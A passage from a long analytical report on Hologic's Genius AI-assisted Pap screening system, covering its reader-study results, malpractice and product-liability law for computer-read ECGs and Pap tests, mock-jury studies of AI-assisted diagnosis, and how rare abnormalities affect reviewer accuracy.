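Compared with manual reading, Genius raised sensitivity for HSIL or worse by 7.5 percentage points and lowered specificity by 2.4 points. Most American laboratories considering Genius probably already use an imager, and for them the gain in sensitivity is 3.6 points, with a 95 percent range from 0.0 to 7.4.

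The fixed order of the readings could explain part of the gain. In the last three rows of the table, sensitivity rises and specificity falls with each successive reading. Either better technology or practice could produce that pattern. By the time the teams used Genius, they had seen every slide twice and had probably noticed that the study contained many abnormal ones. That could have made them more inclined to call cells high-grade. The researchers shuffled the slides before each reading, which makes individual slides harder to remember but doesn't remove this effect.

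The high share of abnormal slides in the study, including 15 percent with HSIL or worse, probably also raised the number of false alarms. With Genius, the teams classified 2.2 percent of normal slides as ASC-H or higher, compared with 1.2 percent under the microscope. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* that after ProPath, a large Dallas laboratory, adopted Genius, only 0.6 percent of all its results were ASC-H or higher, correct results included, so the 2.2 percent can't be typical of routine practice there.

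Unlike the ThinPrep imager's trial, the study also doesn't show how often scanning fails. The researchers excluded slides that were broken, dilute or otherwise unreadable, and one more because its coverslip was scratched. A laboratory switching to Genius would need to count its own scanning failures, since each slide that won't scan needs a full manual review.

### One laboratory supplied nearly all the gain

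The overall improvement hides very different results at the four laboratories. The table shows sensitivity for HSIL or worse.

| Laboratory | ThinPrep tests a year | Manual | Genius | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,000 | 74.5% | 79.4% | +4.9 |
| 2 | 239,750 | 87.4% | 77.5% | −10.0 |
| 3 | 329,500 | 54.4% | 83.8% | +29.4 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 78.3% | 86.7% | +8.3 |

Across the study, the teams correctly called 64 more readings HSIL or worse with Genius than with the microscope. Laboratory 3, whose manual readings were by far the worst, accounted for 60 of them. At the other three laboratories combined, sensitivity for high-grade disease was 80.7 percent with Genius and 80.1 percent with manual reading, while specificity was 1.9 points lower with Genius.

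The loss at laboratory 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95 percent range runs from 4.1 to 17.0 points. Its teams also became less sensitive at the three lower thresholds. They had been the best manual readers in the study, so they had the least room to improve, and their sensitivity could fall furthest if the gallery drew their attention away from cells they would have found themselves.

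The laboratories' sensitivities ranged over 33 percentage points with manual reading and nine with Genius. That consistency is valuable to a patient who doesn't know which laboratory will read her test. But a laboratory with strong manual readers can't assume the average result applies to it. Hologic warns that performance may vary with patients and reading practices, so such a laboratory would be wise to compare the methods on its own slides before switching.

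### Better grading and missed cancers

In these sensitivities, as in the ThinPrep imager's trial, a high-grade slide counts as missed if the reader put it in a milder category. Calling it negative is a worse mistake, because the woman may get no follow-up. The next table shows how often the teams called abnormal slides negative.

| True category | Readings | Called negative with Genius | Called negative manually |
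|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | 459 | 113 (24.6%) | 118 (25.7%) |
| Atypical glandular cells | 21 | 7 (33.3%) | 7 (33.3%) |
| LSIL | 579 | 11 (1.9%) | 31 (5.4%) |
| ASC-H | 210 | 19 (9.0%) | 30 (14.3%) |
| HSIL | 762 | 23 (3.0%) | 23 (3.0%) |
| Cancer | 96 | 4 (4.2%) | 1 (1.0%) |

For HSIL, the number of readings called negative did not change. The gain in sensitivity came from better grading of slides that the teams had already recognised as abnormal. They put 80 HSIL readings in the milder ASC-US or LSIL categories with manual reading, but only 38 with Genius. This matters because a woman with a mild result may wait longer for treatment, but it is a smaller benefit than finding high-grade disease that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

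Much of the lost specificity also came from grading abnormal slides too high. The teams wrongly put a slide at or above the HSIL threshold in 119 more readings. Of this net increase, 84 were on slides that the panel had classed as LSIL or ASC-H and 18 were on normal slides. A woman with LSIL whose slide is called HSIL may have an unnecessary biopsy or treatment, but she does have an abnormality.

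The result for cancer is worrying but very uncertain. The 96 readings came from only 32 slides, each read by three teams. Four readings with Genius were negative. With the microscope, the same teams had called two of these four cancer, one HSIL and one negative. The four readings could come from as few as two slides. A difference of three readings could easily be chance, and sensitivity for the exact category of cancer was 66.7 percent with both methods. But the teams had already read these slides twice before they used Genius, which should have made a missed cancer less likely. The study was far too small to show that Genius is as safe as a microscope for cancer.

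### Were the missed cells in the gallery?

Hologic tested the network's selection separately on 37 slides from the reader study, 30 of them abnormal, five from each abnormal category. It scanned every slide three times on each of three scanners. Three cytotechnologists then labelled every image in every gallery without knowing the panel's diagnosis. In all 810 evaluations of the abnormal slides, the cytotechnologist found at least two abnormal images, and the median was 13.

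The test is too small to show that the gallery includes abnormal cells from every abnormal slide, and therefore that every abnormal slide the teams called negative was a recognition error. Its 810 evaluations involve only 30 different slides, so the results are compatible with a gallery that contains no abnormal cells for up to 9.5 percent of abnormal slides. In the reader study, the teams called 8.3 percent of abnormal readings negative. Based on this test alone, selection errors could account for all of those misses.

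The test slides may also have been easy. Every gallery from the five HSIL slides contained at least 12 images that the cytotechnologist considered abnormal, and a reader would be unlikely to overlook all of them. The HSIL slides that the teams missed probably had fewer abnormal cells. Labelling every image also demands more attention than ordinary screening. Even then, the cytotechnologists reported an abnormal image in 16 percent of their evaluations of normal slides, so some of the "abnormal" cells in the other galleries may have been normal.

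The reader study gives a tighter limit on selection errors. Three readers at each laboratory saw the same slides, so all three should have missed the abnormality if the gallery contained no abnormal cells. The share of abnormal slides with a selection error therefore can't be larger than the miss rate of the laboratory's best reader. At one laboratory, the readers missed 18.7, 9.3 and 8.8 percent of the abnormal slides. The third reader must have recognised more than half of the abnormal slides that the first reader missed.

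By the same reasoning, selection errors occurred on at most about 5 percent of abnormal slides across all four laboratories, and recognition errors account for at least 36 percent of the misses. The true share is probably higher, because even the best reader will have overlooked some cells in the gallery. The calculation assumes that nobody found the cells by searching the rest of the image or called the slide abnormal for the wrong reason. Both probably happened sometimes, since the teams called 9 percent of normal slides abnormal.

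Hologic or an independent group could settle the question by having experts look for abnormal cells in the stored galleries of the missed slides. This would be much easier than MAVARIC's re-examination of glass slides. The experts could start with the 23 HSIL readings and four cancer readings that the teams called negative with Genius.

### How the rows may suggest a diagnosis

The row in which a cell appears in the Genius gallery reflects how the network has classified it. A reader may be more inclined to call a doubtful cell high-grade if it appears among others that look high-grade, and might not look twice at the same cell in a row of harmless ones. The gallery therefore reveals more of the software's classification than the imager's unlabelled fields do, but less than the printed diagnosis on an ECG, and a reader could anchor on it as the junior doctors in Brno may have done.

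The study's results are compatible with such an effect. Readers using Genius called LSIL slides HSIL in 66 readings, compared with 22 under the microscope. They also reported infectious organisms more often, in 17.6 percent of readings, compared with 12.3 percent for manual reading and 11.7 percent for the imager. Nobody checked these reports against an independent diagnosis, so some may be infections that the other methods missed and others may be mistakes.

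Grouping the images in rows is only one possible explanation. Showing the most abnormal cells together on one screen, in any order, could make a slide look worse than when those cells are scattered among thousands of normal ones. Practice could also have contributed. To isolate the effect of the rows, researchers could show readers the same 30 images in grouped and in shuffled order and compare their diagnoses. If shuffling reduced false high-grade calls without reducing true ones, Hologic would have a good reason to change the display.

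Grouping lets a reader compare similar cells side by side, and the rows help with tasks that the ThinPrep imager did badly. Readers using Genius called unsatisfactory samples either unsatisfactory or abnormal in 80.4 percent of readings, compared with 61.8 percent with the microscope. The automatic cell count may have contributed to the difference.

### What other laboratories found

In two later comparisons, readers also found more high-grade disease with Genius. Doxtader, Ooms and colleagues, in *Papanicolaou test interpretation utilizing the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, had three cytotechnologists read 596 tests both with Genius and manually. Sensitivity for high-grade disease was 100 percent with Genius and 86 percent with manual review, while specificity was 93 and 98 percent, respectively. The FDA study also showed higher sensitivity and lower specificity with Genius.

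In *Comparison of the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, readers used Genius on 1,994 slides that a laboratory had already screened with the ThinPrep imager. This is a different study from the FDA's, which also used 1,994 slides. The two methods gave the same category for 86.6 percent of slides. The researchers raised the figure to 97.3 percent by considering biopsies, later tests and a second look at the slides on which the methods disagreed. The lower figure is the better measure of agreement, because rechecking only the disagreements misses slides that both methods got wrong.

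In *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening*, a University of Michigan study, readers raised fewer false alarms with Genius, calling 17 of 153 normal cases abnormal, compared with 29 using the microscope. They called 40 of 155 abnormal cases negative with Genius, including three of the 33 HSIL cases, and 48 with the microscope, including four HSIL cases. These high miss rates may overstate how often readers missed abnormal cells with either method. The laboratory had made new slides from leftover fluid and judged the readings against reports on the original slides, and some of the new slides may have contained no abnormal cells.

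Elishaev and Zhao, in *Assessment of the efficacy and accuracy of cervical cytology screening*, reported a sensitivity of 98.2 to 100 percent for ASC-US or worse on 890 previously diagnosed tests. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, the study counted a result as correct when at least two of three pathologists agreed with it. That standard is easier to meet than requiring a single reader to be right, because if each pathologist independently missed 10 percent of abnormal slides, two or more would miss the same slide only 2.8 percent of the time. But in routine US screening, one cytotechnologist may be the only person who looks at a negative slide.

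Elishaev and Zhao also say that Genius "functioned as a stand‐alone system". The phrase could mislead readers of the abstract, because people still made the diagnoses. AutoPap could clear a slide without human review, but the FDA has not authorised Genius to do so.

The ProPath comparison, described earlier for its review times, guarded better against practice effects than the FDA study did. One pair of readers used the ThinPrep imager first and the other used Genius first, each on 750 consecutive cases. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* reports that readers called 10.0 percent of cases abnormal with Genius and 6.3 percent with the imager. Readers agreed with 74 of the laboratory's 87 original abnormal reports when using Genius and 66 when using the imager, a difference that could be due to chance. They agreed with 92.0 percent of the original negative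 reports when using Genius, compared with 96.1 percent when using the imager.

The extra abnormal calls may include disease that the original readers missed. ProPath's normal workflow used the imager, so the original reports are also likely to agree with the imager more often than with Genius. The extra calls made more work for pathologists, who reviewed 247 cases with Genius and 153 with the imager. Only six of the 1,500 cases had an original report of ASC-H or HSIL, too few to show which method is better for serious disease.

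Hologic employees co-wrote the Michigan study, the ProPath study and the one by Doxtader and colleagues. The results may still be right, but a large trial with biopsies, randomised reading order and no company involvement would be more convincing, as MAVARIC was for the older imagers.

### Routine use since 2024

ProPath began using Genius for patients in August 2024. Weatherhead and colleagues, one of whom works for Hologic, compared the laboratory's results before and after that date in 512,177 cases. The laboratory handled about the same number of cytotechnologist reviews each day with 8.1 cytotechnologists instead of 10.4. Negative reports went out an average of 14 hours sooner.

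The laboratory also reported more abnormalities. As a share of all tests, ASC-US results, the least certain category, rose by 36 percent, LSIL by 25 percent and ASC-H or worse by 14 percent. Weatherhead and colleagues interpret the increase as better detection, but acknowledge that they had no biopsies to confirm this and that some of the increase could reflect readers learning a new system. The same pattern could also appear if readers had become quicker to call doubtful cells atypical. The share of ASC-US cases that test positive for HPV would help to distinguish this from better detection.

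Some of the work moved from cytotechnologists to pathologists, who together reviewed 145 cases a day, up from 106. Fewer pathologists shared these cases, so each reviewed nearly twice as many a day. They still read faster on screen than on glass, but their time is expensive, and each additional abnormal report can mean another appointment for a patient.

ProPath's cytotechnologists still do quality-control rescreening by searching the whole glass slide under a microscope. They may therefore find abnormal cells that the network left out of the gallery, which a second reading of the same gallery could not reveal. If they checked the stored gallery each time they found a missed abnormality, the laboratory could count its selection errors and recognition errors separately during routine work.

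## Who is liable when a confirmed reading is wrong

When a confirmed reading is wrong, an American patient will usually sue the physician who signed it or the laboratory that reported it. The patient has to prove more than the mistake, because careful reviewers also miss things. A claim against the manufacturer is realistic for some machines, but federal law largely protects the makers of others.

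### What the patient has to prove

In a malpractice case, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused an injury by breaching it, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides the case after hearing experts hired by each side. The jury considers what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in similar circumstances.

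An emergency physician who acts on an ECG and a cardiologist who signs it the next day can face very different claims for the same mistake.

| | Emergency physician | Over-reading cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Comes from treating the patient | Usually comes from interpreting the patient's test, even without meeting the patient |
| Breach | Would a careful emergency physician have seen the error? | Would a careful cardiologist have seen it? |
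| Causation | Would a correct reading have changed the treatment? | Would a correction the next day still have helped? |

Suppose the computer reads an electrocardiogram as "normal" for a man with chest pain and a blocked artery, and the emergency physician sends him home. If he sues, his expert witness will testify that the signs were visible on the electrocardiogram. The defence can answer that cardiologists often miss blocked arteries too, so missing one does not prove carelessness.

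If the man's artery was still partly open on Tuesday, a phone call could have brought him back for treatment, and the cardiologist who mistakenly confirmed "normal" that day may have deprived him of that chance. If the blockage had already destroyed heart muscle overnight, the cardiologist made the same error but caused none of that damage.

The cardiologist faces more legal risk when the error is a false report of atrial fibrillation. Patients may take blood thinners for years, so a correction the next day would prevent nearly all the unnecessary treatment. If the patient later has a serious bleed, both the doctor who prescribed the drug and the cardiologist who confirmed the diagnosis could plausibly be sued. Blaming the computer is a weak defence for either of them, because checking its reading was their job.

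### ECG lawsuits and the computer's reading

Published rulings about a physician who signed a wrong computer ECG reading are hard to find. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, so the scarcity of rulings is poor evidence that such claims are rare.

Ryan Shuirman, a North Carolina defence lawyer, told Kusterbeck that he had recently seen many claims in which a computer's finding on an ECG or scan became the central issue. In the typical case he described, the computer reports a bundle branch block in a patient with chest pain. The emergency physician sees no obvious heart attack and never mentions the block. The patient's lawyer can later argue that the doctor ignored the computer's warning. Shuirman advises doctors to write down why they disagree with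 a finding.

A lawsuit that Pilcher summarised in *Medical Malpractice Insights* appears to be similar. An emergency physician read the ECG of a 34-year-old man with crushing chest pain as normal. The summary's title, "So you think you're smarter than the EKG computer", implies that the computer had read the ECG as abnormal.

In both examples, the doctor passed over a finding. When a doctor instead accepts a wrong "normal" reading, a lawyer has no printed warning to show the jury, which may be one reason lawyers talk less about those cases.

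A New Jersey appeals ruling suggests that patients don't need to explain why the software failed. Holland & Knight (2018), a law firm, describes a family's claim over a physician's prescribing program that had combined two drugs known to be harmful together. The trial court excluded the family's expert, a cardiologist, because he was not a software expert, but the appeals court reversed that decision in March 2018. By the same reasoning, a cardiologist who doesn't know how an electrocardiogram program works could still testify that a tracing plainly contradicts the signed report. However, the ruling concerned drugs and binds only New Jersey courts.

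### Pap lawsuits and hindsight

Pap tests have produced far more visible litigation than electrocardiograms. In 1994, Pap tests accounted for a third of malpractice cases in anatomic pathology, the branch that examines cells and tissue, but 77 percent of the money paid out, according to Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk*.

The federal five-year look-back helped supply evidence for lawsuits. The pathologist Barbara Crothers told Paxton (2015) that laboratories re-examining old slides for the look-back may find something atypical in 50 to 90 percent of cases. In Rhode Island, the health department made a hospital rescreen a series of slides and issue amended reports. Patients then filed 15 lawsuits, including some patients who did not have cervical cancer.

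These re-examinations are prone to hindsight bias, because someone who knows that cancer followed will search harder and interpret doubtful cells differently. In 1998 the College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology published guidelines to counter this bias in lawsuits. Several reviewers examine the patient's slides mixed with normal and abnormal slides from other people, without knowing which slides are hers or what happened to her. Under the guidelines, a laboratory has breached its duty only if the reviewers consistently find that it missed a significant abnormality.

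In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to make blinded slide review a condition for expert testimony. Christina Adams had five Pap tests between 2006 and 2008, and in 2009 learned that she had cervical cancer that had spread to her lymph nodes. Her expert, the Johns Hopkins pathologist Dorothy Rosenthal, reviewed the slides for about 90 minutes, knowing the diagnosis. She judged the laboratory's staff by what a cytotechnology student should recognise the day after graduating, and concluded that they had fallen short.

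The trial judge excluded Rosenthal's opinion because she had not reviewed the slides blind, which left Adams without evidence of a breach. The appeals court reversed. It called the guidelines "policy proposals" to limit the liability of the organisations' own members, and noted that they required blind review only from the patient's side. The laboratory's expert had not worked blind either. The court held that a jury could weigh the risk of hindsight bias after hearing Rosenthal cross-examined. It did not decide whether the laboratory had been negligent.

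Rosenthal's 90 minutes average about 18 minutes a test, although some of that time may have been spent on photographs. Crothers said that a cytotechnologist normally takes at most ten minutes a slide, and wondered whether the cells had been hard to find.

### What a blinded review can show

Jack Bierig, a lawyer who helped develop the guidelines, compared blinded review to a police line-up. A witness who sees only the suspect is likely to identify the suspect, and an expert who sees only a cancer patient's slides is likely to find something abnormal on them.

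An invented example shows how much information this loses. Suppose 95 percent of competent screeners would recognise the abnormal cells on one slide, but only 50 percent would recognise those on another. A screener who missed the cells was probably careless on the first slide but not on the second. An expert who knows the outcome and has plenty of time might find the cells on both. The table shows what would happen if five screeners read each slide blind.

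| Result of the blinded review | Easy slide | Hard slide |
|---|---|---|
| All five find the abnormality | 77% | 3% |
| At least four of the five find it | 98% | 19% |

Blinded review separates the two slides well, but its results depend heavily on what counts as a "consistent" finding. Requiring all five reviewers to agree would defeat almost a quarter of the claims about slides that nearly anyone should have caught. The appeals court was therefore right not to make blinded review a condition for suing. Still, a jury that has the results of a blinded review will judge the case better than a jury that hears only from experts who knew the outcome. Bierig has since suggested that the guidelines should apply equally to both sides' experts.

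A fair review of a slide screened with the ThinPrep imager also has to begin with the same 22 fields the imager showed the cytotechnologist. An expert who searches the whole slide may find abnormal cells that the cytotechnologist never saw and had no instruction to look for. If the laboratory has kept the coordinates of the fields, reviewers could check whether the abnormal cells were in them.

### How common Pap claims are now

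Claims over Pap tests and similar samples fell sharply at one large insurer. The Doctors Company averaged 19.7 a year from 1995 to 1997, seven from 1998 to 2003 and 1.4 from 2004 to 2010, according to figures from the pathologist David Troxel that Paxton reports. The drop began when the guidelines appeared, but laboratories were also adopting liquid-based slides, imagers and HPV testing during these years. The fall in risk to each laboratory can't be calculated without knowing how many the company insured.

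The remaining claims are expensive, averaging $596,455 among those the company closed from 1999 to 2010. *Cervical Cancer Screening*, published by the MPL Association, an insurers' trade group, still lists missed or delayed diagnosis of cervical cancer among the most common claims in obstetrics and gynaecology, and describes delay claims as difficult to defend.

### Was it negligent not to use a machine?

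When PAPNET and AutoPap reached the market, lawyers considered whether a laboratory could be negligent for not using them. Bierig, then general counsel of the College of American Pathologists, told Relias Media that PAPNET was not the standard of care, and that research showing it could catch some misses did not oblige anyone to buy it. Neil Rosen, a health care lawyer in Pittsburgh, agreed that a laboratory that otherwise met the standard probably would not be liable for screening without it. A Florida clinic decided against PAPNET in 1997, partly because its pathologists were unenthusiastic and patients would have had to pay about $40 each.

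*Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, a 1998 Oncology NEWS International article that strongly favours AutoPap, predicted that a doctor's failure to recommend automated screening probably would not win a case on its own but could count against the doctor. Its sequel, *Reducing Malpractice Risk From False-Negative Pap Smear Tests*, advised doctors to tell patients about the option and record doing so. Neither these articles nor Relias Media's cites a verdict on the question, so they show that lawyers took the argument seriously but not that it ever succeeded.

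A laboratory that still screens liquid-based slides manually could answer the argument by citing MAVARIC, the Manchester trial in which manual reading found more cases of serious disease than the imagers did, though the argument might seem stronger now that imagers are common in large laboratories.

### When a patient can sue the manufacturer

Manufacturers' instructions leave the interpretation to the reviewer. According to the FDA's summary for Hologic's Genius, qualified cytotechnologists and pathologists are responsible for using appropriate safeguards to ensure their interpretation is valid. This helps Hologic argue that a missed diagnosis was the reader's fault, particularly if the reader skipped part of the gallery. The argument is weaker if the gallery contained no abnormal cells.

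The learned-intermediary doctrine gives manufacturers further protection. Most American states apply it to prescription drugs and many medical devices. It lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the professional who uses the product, rather than the patient. The doctrine fits ECG machines well because the user is often the treating physician. It fits Pap screening less well because the cytotechnologist is not a physician and the doctor who ordered the test may never have seen the machine's instructions. The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient can still argue that the machine's design was defective.

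Manufacturers' strongest protection is federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state-law claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's coronary artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review. The Supreme Court held that the patient could not use state law to impose safety requirements different from, or additional to, those the FDA had approved. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design.

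In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had taken a different view of devices that the FDA clears because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That review focuses on similarity, so it generally does not bar state-law claims.

| Machine | Route to the US market | Claim that the design was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Most ECG software | Clearance as equivalent to an existing device | Generally possible |
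| ThinPrep Imaging System | Premarket approval, 2003 | Generally barred |
| Genius | De Novo authorisation, 2024 | Not settled by either Supreme Court ruling |

A patient whose abnormal cells lay outside the 22 fields might argue that the imager should have shown more. There was little evidence for choosing 22. In a test described in the approval summary for Cytyc's imager, two cytotechnologists reviewed 208 slides manually and then with different numbers of fields. The first missed three of 18 abnormal cases manually, four with 15 fields, two with 20 and five with 25. The second missed none manually, three with 15 fields, one with 20 and two with 25. Cytyc settled on 20 fields and added two more to show clusters of cells. More fields should not make a reader miss more cases, so the differences between 20 and 25 were probably due to chance.

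After *Riegel*, however, a jury could not hold the company liable for following the approved design, even if the jurors thought 22 fields were too few. The summary lists choosing the wrong fields as a risk that could delay a woman's diagnosis.

A patient may have no good claim against anyone if the cytotechnologist examined every field the instructions required, the laboratory used an approved machine correctly, and preemption protects the manufacturer. Barroeta and colleagues traced a few misses to the imager's choice of fields, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

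The outcome is harder to predict with Genius. Hologic could argue that the FDA's special controls are specific federal requirements and should block state-law claims, as premarket approval does. A patient could reply that the De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices and lacks the full review that mattered in *Riegel*. The laboratory is also more exposed to liability than with the older imager, because the reader had the whole slide on screen and a lawyer can ask why nobody searched it.

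### The European Union from December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue manufacturers over products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

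*Explainability matters* (2025) argues that patients may sue the practitioner even when an AI system has malfunctioned, because proving a defect in the machine is so complicated. Under the new rules, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

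In a case over a missed cancer, the stored Genius gallery would be obvious evidence to request. The claimant would not automatically win if the gallery contained no abnormal cells, because every screening method misses some disease and the law does not require perfect safety. Each country's own law would still govern claims against laboratories and doctors.

### What mock jurors decide

Real verdicts are scarce, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Penn State describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. The table shows the results for the brain-bleed case used in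 both studies.

| What the jurors heard | Study | Share who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Brown | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | Brown | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | Brown | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Brown | nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the alert | Penn State | nearly 75% |
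| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the alert | Penn State | 53% |

A physician who confirms a wrong "normal" ECG is in roughly the same position as the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. The AI's matching error gave that radiologist little protection by itself, since the difference between 56 and 50 percent could be chance. A radiologist who rejected a correct alert was in a much worse legal position.

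Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis, repeating an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021). Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated the doctor's decision from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. The table regroups the American ratings by the dose the patient received.

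| Dose given | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI supported the dose given, whichever dose it was. The effect is modest, and the researchers had excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, also rated the doctor lower for rejecting advice to give the standard dose.

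Jurors may also shift blame from a machine to its user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to a generative AI system. When they learned that the system could not legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim and the user. For an ECG or Pap test, the user would be the reviewer.

None of these experiments involved an ECG or a Pap test, and participants read a short case alone instead of sitting through a trial. The experiments are better evidence of which facts influence jurors than of how often real reviewers would lose lawsuits.

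### Does the threat of a lawsuit make review careful?

The threat of liability gives reviewers reasons to check the computer's reading. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on an AI system uncritically could amount to negligence. Shuirman's advice also encourages review, because a doctor who has to explain why a reported bundle branch block is wrong will probably look at the tracing.

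But this pressure applies mainly to findings the computer has printed. When the computer prints "normal" and misses something, the doctor has no particular statement to rebut. Physicians in the American studies by Bogun and by Smith could be sued for malpractice but still left many of the computer's atrial fibrillation errors uncorrected. They might have left more without the threat of liability, but the threat clearly did not make their review reliable.

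Some laboratories signed reports as a matter of routine. CAP Today describes a lawsuit over Pap tests from the 1980s in which every report carried a pathologist's signature, even when no pathologist had looked at the slide.

The legal risks also favour over-calling, at least for Pap tests. In 1998 Oncology NEWS International stated that nobody had ever filed a malpractice claim over a false-positive Pap result. If that is roughly true, a reader who calls doubtful cells atypical runs almost no legal risk, while one who calls them normal could cost the laboratory hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Chicago cytopathologist DeMay told CancerNetwork that lawsuits were holding his profession to an impossible standard of perfection. Over-calling an ECG is riskier, because a patient falsely diagnosed with atrial fibrillation may be given a drug that causes bleeding.

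Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both radiology studies, believes that radiologists already feel this pressure: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He argues that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. This is plausible, but the mock-jury studies measured jurors' reactions, not radiologists' behavior. Researchers could test the claim for Pap tests by comparing laboratories before and after their states changed the limits on malpractice awards. If fear of lawsuits causes over-calling, laboratories should report fewer ASC-US results after limits are tightened, and a higher share of those results should be HPV-positive.

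Liability probably affects employers more than it affects individual reviewers. Adams sued the laboratory company, and in *Failure to diagnose cervical cancer leads to $9.6 million liability* a medical centre was liable for a technician's missed slides. Cytotechnologists can't buy a better imager or reduce their daily slide load, but an employer can do both and has a financial reason to if claims are expensive enough.

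An employer can also require physicians to record their own reading before they see the machine's. Mock jurors were much more lenient towards the radiologist who had done this, and the practice might also keep ECG readers from anchoring on the computer's reading. One of the ten interviewed physicians worried that documenting whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their liability. That worry is reasonable, since a record showing that the physician changed a correct first reading to match the computer's mistake would be strong evidence for the patient. It is unknown whether reading twice would protect a physician when the machine misses an abnormality (AJMC, 2026). A missed abnormality is the error an over-reader most needs to catch when the computer reads an ECG as normal.

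## What happens to reviewers' skill and attention over time

A rule that requires review can stay the same for decades while the review gets weaker. Reviewers may miss more errors because errors have become rare, lose skills they seldom practise, or come to trust the machine too much. Experiments, including some with cytologists, have measured the effect of rarity, but much less is known about fading skill and growing trust.

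### Why readers miss more when abnormalities are rare

People searching for something rare miss it more often than if it were common, even when they have unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper, describes the first visual-search experiment on it. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

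Cytologists also miss a larger share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Researchers asked cytologists in Boston and South Wales to judge photographs of cells. In some sets half the images were abnormal, and in others only 2 or 5 percent were. The Boston group missed 17 percent of the abnormalities when they were common and 30 percent when they were rare. The Welsh group, who saw different images, missed 27 and 42 percent. The cytologists did not have to search for the cells, so these were recognition errors.

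Readers might miss more because they get worse at telling abnormal cells from normal ones, or because they want stronger evidence before calling a cell abnormal. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of abnormal cases that a reader calls abnormal, *F* the share of normal cases that the reader calls abnormal, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Then

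discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher criterion means that the reader is more reluctant to call anything abnormal.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

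The best evidence from real medical work concerns mammograms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening.

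The false alarm rate was 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. Applying the formulas to the pooled rates gives a criterion of −0.28 and discrimination of 1.79 in the laboratory, compared with 0.16 and 1.37 in the clinic. The radiologists were less ready to report cancer in the clinic, as expected, but they may also have been worse at recognising it there. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

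### Vaccination and HPV-first screening

HPV vaccination makes high-grade lesions rarer, so the low-prevalence effect predicts that cytologists will miss a larger share of those that remain. Teoh, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Test Performance of Cervical Cytology Among Adults*, studied 46,988 patients aged 21 to 35. Among patients with abnormal Pap results, 17.4 percent of the vaccinated and 21.3 percent of the unvaccinated were diagnosed with CIN2+ (serious precancer or cancer). This is evidence of more false alarms per true finding in vaccinated patients, but it doesn't show whether cytologists missed more disease.

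HPV-first screening has the opposite effect on the slides that reach a cytologist. The laboratory tests each sample for HPV and examines the cells only if the test is positive. Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues (2022), in *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening*, compared the two approaches at six English laboratories where the same staff read slides from both. Several figures in the table are calculated from the study's counts. Colposcopy is an examination of the cervix with a magnifying instrument.

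| | Cytology first | HPV first |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 931,539 | 403,269 |
| Slides read at first screening, per 100 women | 100 | 12 |
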